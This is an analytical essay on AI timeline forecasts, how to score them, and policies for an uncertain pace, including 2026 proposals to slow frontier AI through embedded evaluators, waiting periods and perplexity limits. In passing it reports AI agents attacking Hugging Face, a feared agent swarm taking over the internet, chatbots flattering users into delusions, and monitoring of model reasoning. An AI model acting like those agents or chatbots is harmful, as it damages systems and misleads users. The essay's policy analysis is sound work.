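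In 2018, Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Recent growth has been far too slow for a four-year doubling. His forecast would fail if his one-in-three case came true and superintelligence quickly transformed the economy. The two forecasts could both be right only if superintelligence took years to have much effect on output. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same world as he might have a decade ago.

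In a conversation that Patel published on November 27, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%. Erdil's own wording was 10% to 20% over three years. They agreed on much of what to do.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether better AI software could keep speeding up research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to this feedback loop running long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will automate the whole research process in 2027. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that. His expectation assumes research can fix those weaknesses without much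 more computing power, which Erdil doubts.

Other forecasters have given estimates closer to Erdil's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that progress in the next few years would match the advances of 2018 to 2024 in only two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

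Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible. He also asks why so many people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Several forecasters changed their forecasts at the same time, but this is weak confirmation because they were reacting to the same study, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence.

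In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". He was clearer than before about what would change his mind. But in the keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people and AI to achieve more together.

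Naam is more critical of the forecasts themselves. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* overestimates the length of task that AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that this is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would close the gap in a little over two years. His conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that reliable performance on real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores.

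Some people expect AGI fairly early but think it will spread slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who helped write the well-known fast scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts how long it will then take for AI to actually do half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Adding the two medians, which is only a rough way to combine them, gives a date around 2044. That is surprisingly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades".

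### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI improves on tests. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

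People who study AI research also underestimated how much it would speed up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress in 2026 would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a factor of about 2, although 1.3 is still just within the range it considers possible. Even Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends speeding up as they have at only about 4%.

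His 2021 forecast placed some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda, which had not appeared by the time of a 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten.

Forecasts about a whole profession, or about intelligence in general, have more often been too fast. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nine years later, American hospitals were short of radiologists, and following his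 advice would have made the shortage worse. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so software that read scans perfectly would still do only part of their job.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a deadline that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction as a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen along the way, so that outsiders could judge the forecast long before its deadline.

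Good short-term forecasts don't necessarily show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The later group predicted the year's progress slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Even forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can disagree about what those scores mean for the economy.

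### How to score a probability

A forecast that gives a probability cannot be simply right or wrong after one event. Forecasters often use the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If no such system exists by then, his Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But he gave that outcome a 40% chance. If he made ten such forecasts at 60% and six came true, he would be perfectly calibrated and average 0.24, whereas forecasts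 of 100% would have averaged 0.40. Forecasters therefore score better on average by stating their real uncertainty than by sounding sure. Hinton gave no number, but if "obviously" meant 95%, he would score 0.90 if he were wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how much one result should change a reader's trust in Kokotajlo or Erdil. In this example, Kokotajlo's "above 50%" is taken as 55%, and the reader initially trusts both men equally.

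| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | 55% | 20% |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Reader's trust afterward if it happens | 73% | 27% |
| Reader's trust afterward if it doesn't | 36% | 64% |

(The last two rows compare the probabilities that each man gave to what happened. If no explosion comes, these are 45% and 80%, and 45 is 36% of the total of 125.)

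If 2028 ended without dramatic change from AI, that would favor Erdil's view but not refute Kokotajlo's. Several missed forecasts would be stronger evidence, but if they all followed from one belief, such as the belief in a strong feedback loop in software, they would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

The most useful forecasts to check are those that come due soon and on which the two sides differ. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much, so success would hardly favor either of them, though failure would count against both. Kokotajlo's forecast that companies will probably automate all of AI research in 2027 is a better test, but it applies only if they don't slow down substantially.

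## Preparing institutions when the pace is unknown

Governments, schools and courts can't wait to find out which forecasters are right, because their decisions take years to have an effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

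In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how the Act's drafters kept writing rules for the current kind of AI, only to find that the field had moved on. He adds that SB 1047, a Californian bill, relied on thresholds for computing power, so within a year it would have had trouble classifying the best systems.

Training people takes even longer. An American radiologist spends about 13 years in college, medical school and hospital training. A student who started college in 2016, when Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, will finish in 2029. The table compares such delays with a 30-year shift to AI and a three-year one.

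| Process | Length | Compared with a 30-year shift | Compared with a 3-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American presidential term | 4 years | 13% | 1.3 times as long |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk rules | 6.6 years | 22% | 2.2 times as long |
| Training an American radiologist | 13 years | 43% | 4.3 times as long |

Institutions can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a large relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The IRS was able to start paying households in April because it already had records of their incomes and, for many, their bank details. State unemployment offices, many of which ran old software, struggled for months.

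### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

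MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while human thought and politics mostly don't. If all of them sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. They compare the uneven speedup to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fitting a century's progress into a decade would require research effort to reach roughly 500 times its starting level. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or about 50-fold in a century, and each year of the decade would have to produce ten years' progress, so effort by the end would have to be about ten times higher again. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model gives 600-fold or more, which means almost doubling effort every year for ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario,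 AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is still about a thousand times the raised requirement.

That margin is less safe than it looks, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, and the bottleneck formula doesn't guarantee this. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to research and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited thinking makes research at most 2.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would require an elasticity above about 0.7.

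MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments, and that investors would pay for more laboratories. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine didn't advance at all. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But if most of that progress were in mathematics and software, governments would face very different problems from those of the last century, with new cyberweapons arriving much sooner than new drugs.

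### Which problems can wait for better AI

Someone who expects superintelligence might think making it safe is the only urgent problem, because safe superintelligence could solve the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs without it today is useful mainly for the years until then. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

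Institutions can't leave a problem for future AI to solve if the problem arrives before that AI does. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable AI would not help restore democracy afterward, because the group would control that too.

Other problems need work long before they arise. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the officials who will make the decisions may already be in office. Early rules can also last for decades. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new agreements by around 2027.

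Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after superintelligence and could instead accept a guaranteed 20% share. If its leaders value a share $s$ at $\sqrt{s}$, because each addition to their share matters less than the one before, the guarantee is worth 0.45 to them and the gamble 0.20. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Leaders who are sure they will win, or who care mostly about being ahead of a rival, might refuse the deal even now.

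Preparation can also make AI useful to governments sooner. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing security and purchasing rules takes time, and so does learning when to trust AI's advice.

This test for what can wait requires a guess about the order in which AI will acquire its abilities. It also gives more weight to the benefits of acting early than to the risk of early mistakes. A space treaty that lasts 60 years is valuable if it is good, but a bad one could last just as long.

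### Resilience and the time it takes to build

Narayanan and Kapoor have different priorities because they expect the shift to take decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call on governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in its own right and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control superintelligence, and argue that these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A law that let only three companies train large models might make an accident less likely, but it would give those companies enormous power over prices and make everyone depend on their security.

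Resilience means being able to limit harm and recover from it without having predicted it. A hospital that practices working without its computers is better prepared for an attack, whether by an AI system or by ordinary criminals, and for a power cut. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the idea to less dramatic harms, such as chatbots that flatter users into delusions. Few people predicted that problem, so policymakers needed a good response more than a good forecast.

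But resilience also takes time to build. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If they wait until the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. Institutions are also bad at noticing exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

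One reply, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, is that the steps between a new model and its effects leave chances to intervene even if AI starts to improve itself. This is convincing for medicine or law but less so for hacking, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The reply also assumes the slow pace that is in dispute. But restrictions take time too, as the AI Act shows, so slow institutions are a problem for any policy that requires action.

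Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. They distrust early rules because technology often makes them obsolete. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home recording, and the personal computer soon made most of it irrelevant. Their proposal is attractive because it costs little if AI develops slowly. But experts who work for a regulator aren't available for safety research, and a government could abuse broad emergency powers over AI.

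### Choosing between three policies

A simple example shows how the best policy depends on the probability of each pace. The numbers below are invented, but they reflect the arguments above. They measure harm, with 100 as the worst outcome. If the shift is slow, waiting does no harm, while early restrictions prevent real benefits.

| Policy | Harm if the shift takes decades | Harm if it takes a few years |
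|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 5 | 50 |
| Restrict early | 40 | 20 |

If $p$ is the probability of the fast pace, the expected harm is $100p$ for waiting, $5 + 45p$ for building resilience and $40 - 20p$ for restricting early.

| Probability of the fast pace | Wait | Build resilience | Restrict early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 7.3 | 39 |
| 20% | 20 | **14** | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | **27.5** | 30 |
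| 70% | 70 | 36.5 | **26** |

Waiting is best only if the probability of the fast pace is below about 9%, and restricting early is best only if it is above about 54%. Between those thresholds, resilience is best. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 falls well within that range. If Kokotajlo's "above 50%" is again taken as 55%, restriction scores less than one point higher than resilience. An intelligence explosion isn't quite the same as a fast shift across the whole economy, but the example helps explain how two people with such different forecasts can agree on much of what to do.

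The result also depends on how well each policy works. If resilience takes so long to build that the harm in the fast case is 80 instead of 50, it is the best choice only when the probability of the fast case is between 20% and 37%. If early restrictions do as much damage as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, say 70 instead of 40 in the slow case, resilience stays best up to 68%. People who agree about the pace could therefore still disagree about policy. Under the original figures, someone who wanted only to avoid the worst outcome would restrict early whatever the probabilities, because the harm never exceeds 40.

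Some measures are reasonable whether the shift is fast or slow, because they cost little and don't depend on predicting its date. They include government teams that can test AI systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and backups for critical services. Waiting is the hardest policy to defend, because it is justified only if we are nearly certain that the shift will be slow.

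### Planning for a range of dates

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners shouldn't pick one pace. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. He also shows a wide spread in Kokotajlo's forecast as of March, which gave a 28% chance to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later terms. Under that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

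Ord warns against using this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He also warns against waiting for better evidence, which may come only when it is too late for anything but crude measures. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives his example of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now because it can't build defenses against lava in a year, but it should also start on the defenses in case the eruption comes late enough for it to finish them.

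The same reasoning applies to individual projects. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A project that needs five years, such as writing a book or founding a field of research, loses about a fifth of its expected value. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick project, it can still be expected to do 2.4 times as much. Several forecasters have since shortened their timelines in response to METR's study of Anthropic, but even at a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the longer project would be expected to do 1.5 times as much good.

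Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the early dates, while people who already work on AI safety may give too little to the late ones. In his view, people can prepare for different dates as long as the community as a whole covers the full range. Someone who can influence a decision this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. He also thinks plans for later dates should rely less on today's leading companies and politicians, who may no longer matter by 2035.

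### Rules that start at a measured threshold

Governments can also decide now what they will do once measurements show that AI has reached a given ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if an AI model could give many people expert help with weapons of mass destruction, its developer must add further protections. These must include security against theft, because anyone with a copy of the model can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Models without the dangerous ability would not need such expensive measures.

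Proposals differ mainly in what they measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) would use a verifiable threshold of this kind to trigger a global convention on subjects including safety, democratic institutions and people's economic power once their labor is no longer needed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that applies above a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to danger as software improves. The share of research that AI has automated is more relevant but much harder to measure, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models crossed the company's own threshold for the speed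 of research.

A threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $r$ months, then

$$\text{trigger level} = \frac{\text{dangerous level}}{2^{r/d}}.$$

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, an invented figure, and that horizons double every four months. If a government needs two years to pass a law, it has to start when horizons reach about 31 hours, a level that the best systems have probably passed. If the law already exists and officials need only three months to apply it, they can wait until horizons reach about 1,190 hours. They would then know much more about the danger and be less likely to act on a false alarm.

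This is a good reason to write the law early even if it never takes effect. An article in Transformer made a similar case in 2024 and argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore voluntary promises. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends leaving technical thresholds to a well-staffed authority instead of fixing them in legislation, so that they can change as AI does. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government would need little preparation to make companies slow down and could already do so, but a reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long.

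In the decision example, a prepared trigger might bring the harm to 7 in the slow case and 30 in the fast one, which would make it the best of the four policies for any probability between 9% and 77%. If the trigger had only a 50% chance of working in time, and otherwise left the country with ordinary resilience, that range would narrow to 17–62%. Preparing the trigger would still be worthwhile for most forecasts, but its advantage depends heavily on honest and timely measurements, many of which only the companies can make.

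### Retraining or income support

Pace also determines which policies can protect workers. With 40-year careers and an even spread of ages, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. An occupation that halves over 30 years shrinks by 2.3% a year, so employers could avoid layoffs by hiring almost no newcomers. Young people would have to find other careers, as they did when the telephone exchanges closed. An occupation that halves in three years shrinks by 21% a year, and most of the people who leave lose their jobs in mid-career.

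Retraining is worth more the longer the new job lasts. Suppose a two-year course costs a worker \$60,000 in fees and lost pay, and leads to a job that pays \$15,000 a year more than the worker would otherwise earn. The course pays for itself after four years in the new job. If AI takes over that job after three years, the worker has lost \$15,000 by retraining and has to start again.

The economist Anton Korinek set out three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In the first, AI automates some tasks and creates others, as earlier technologies did. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within about 20 years, and in the third, within about five. In both AGI scenarios, wages rise at first, because people still do essential work that machines can't, and then collapse when machines can do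 everything. Retraining and better schools suit the first scenario. In the AGI scenarios, people eventually need an income that doesn't depend on work, and the five-year scenario leaves hardly any time to design one.

Automatic support would avoid some of the delay. The United States already extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes certain thresholds, without a new vote in Congress. A larger program could work the same way and cost little if mass job losses never came. But the share of people in work, adjusted for age, would be a better trigger than the unemployment rate, which can fall while jobs disappear, as it did in November 2026.

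Paying for such a program is harder. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if wages collapsed, revenue would fall just as the payments rose. A government that expected this would need to arrange taxes on profits or capital, or own a share of the AI companies, before the money ran short. It would also need to know who people are and how to reach them, because the relief payments of 2020 showed that a government can't pay people quickly without that information.

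### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together after a workshop that tried to identify their strongest disagreements about the near future but found none. The statement lists eleven points of agreement.

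Both groups consider AI a normal technology until it becomes what they call strong AGI, which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They agree that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade. They also think AI might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail at simple jobs, such as booking a flight, in 2029.

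The policies both groups agree on are more useful because they don't depend on a date. Both say that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, partly because it helps people learn about its weaknesses and defend against attacks. Both consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and want information about new abilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Anthropic's removal of METR's best evidence shows how hard this will be, even with a company that invites outsiders in.

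Some of the shared forecasts look less likely than they did a year ago. All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Claude's result on the zeros of the Riemann function already looks much like a discovery, though it built on earlier human work.

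The statement leaves the main disagreement open. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from the real world at that world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research to remove most of the remaining weaknesses, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Both groups accept that high benchmark scores exaggerate AI's practical usefulness, but they disagree about how much. Both promised to develop measurements that could show early which future is coming.

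## Proposals to slow the transition

Most plans for schools, courts and governments take the pace of AI as given. During 2026, people who build the most capable systems began to argue that companies and governments should choose the pace. They disagree about what to slow, who should enforce it and whether slowing would cause more deaths than it prevents.

### From an employees' letter to a proposed speed limit

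In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but it argues that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

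People with very different views supported this modest request. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders take a sudden acceleration seriously, but weak evidence that they want to slow down now.

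In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

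His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step may need the government's permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) mentions waivers as one solution.

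Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could bankrupt them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). The White House later moved some way toward Amodei's plan. It set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The chip maker Nvidia has been less cooperative. According to Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the company, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, mostly testified to Congress that he did not know or recall things.

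On November 30, Amodei proposed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes them as risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

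### What would have to stop, and until when

"Slowing AI" could mean limiting research, training, or the use of finished models. Christiano would first limit research into better algorithms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a common limit on how far companies train their models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence.

| What the proposal limits | Who proposes it | When the limit ends |
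|---|---|---|
| Research into better algorithms | Christiano | When companies can protect their models and research secrets |
| Training beyond an agreed level | Pachocki | When people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone |
| Use of a new model in AI research | Amodei | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Use of models that fail safety tests | Amodei | When the model passes |
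| Building or deploying superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Never |

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would slow progress only slightly while AI research is slow, but much more if research became very fast. If developers must wait 60 days before using each new model to help build the next, the feedback loop can complete at most six rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds. If a generation now takes six months, 14 days adds at most 8% to the cycle, and probably less, because developers can keep using older models in the meantime.

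The number of rounds doesn't determine how much AI improves, though. A company could make larger changes in each round, or release many small updates and claim that none of them advances the frontier. A law would have to define "new model" carefully enough to prevent this.

Christiano's pause targets the source of the speed-up more directly. It would last until companies could protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks a company that built superintelligence and then tried to delay its use might have it stolen. In Patel's summary, China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. A new training method might fit in a short document, so it could be easier to steal than a large number of chips.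 This is a strong argument for improving security first, but companies and governments could disagree indefinitely about how much security is enough against a determined state.

### How outsiders could check

A limit is of little use if companies can secretly ignore it, so Amodei mainly proposes embedded evaluators, modeled on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. With enough access, they could inspect computing records and see whether a new model was already being used to develop its successor during the waiting period. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying they could check company practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

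In practice, the access has been narrower. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI but says neither company gives them full "employee-like" access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law, SB 53, and keeps a separate policy of its own. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that evaluators can also see important evidence they are not free to publish. A regulator could enforce a limit based on such evidence only if it, too, had the right to see it.

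Pachocki proposes a number that companies could compare. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he wrote in November, publishes the perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

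$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI reports. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, making it as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The table converts OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
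|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Major new abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not to pass it until people can monitor AI better. One milestone for monitoring could be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Differences in perplexity between models look small next to the differences in their ability. Companies can track perplexity during training, so they could stop before crossing the limit. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not account for.

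But perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes recent models useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved enormously, mostly through later stages of training and longer reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress, and a strict limit today might lead companies to put more effort into the later stages. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture these gains, and he would combine it with other measurements.

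Companies can't yet compare their perplexity scores, because OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code and different companies divide text into tokens differently. An independent evaluator could fix much of this by testing every base model on the same secret text and scoring each one per character instead of per token, but companies would have to hand over models they normally keep private. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention of any other developer agreeing to the plan.

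### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has already delayed some of its own work, though only briefly. It moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety and security aren't good enough by then. It also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Its 14-day rule applies to research on future models but exempts safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

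None of this stops Anthropic's research. Its existing models can still write code and run experiments, and its staff can prepare a better training run for January. If the company uses the six weeks to improve its algorithms, the next model could be more capable than the one it would have trained in November.

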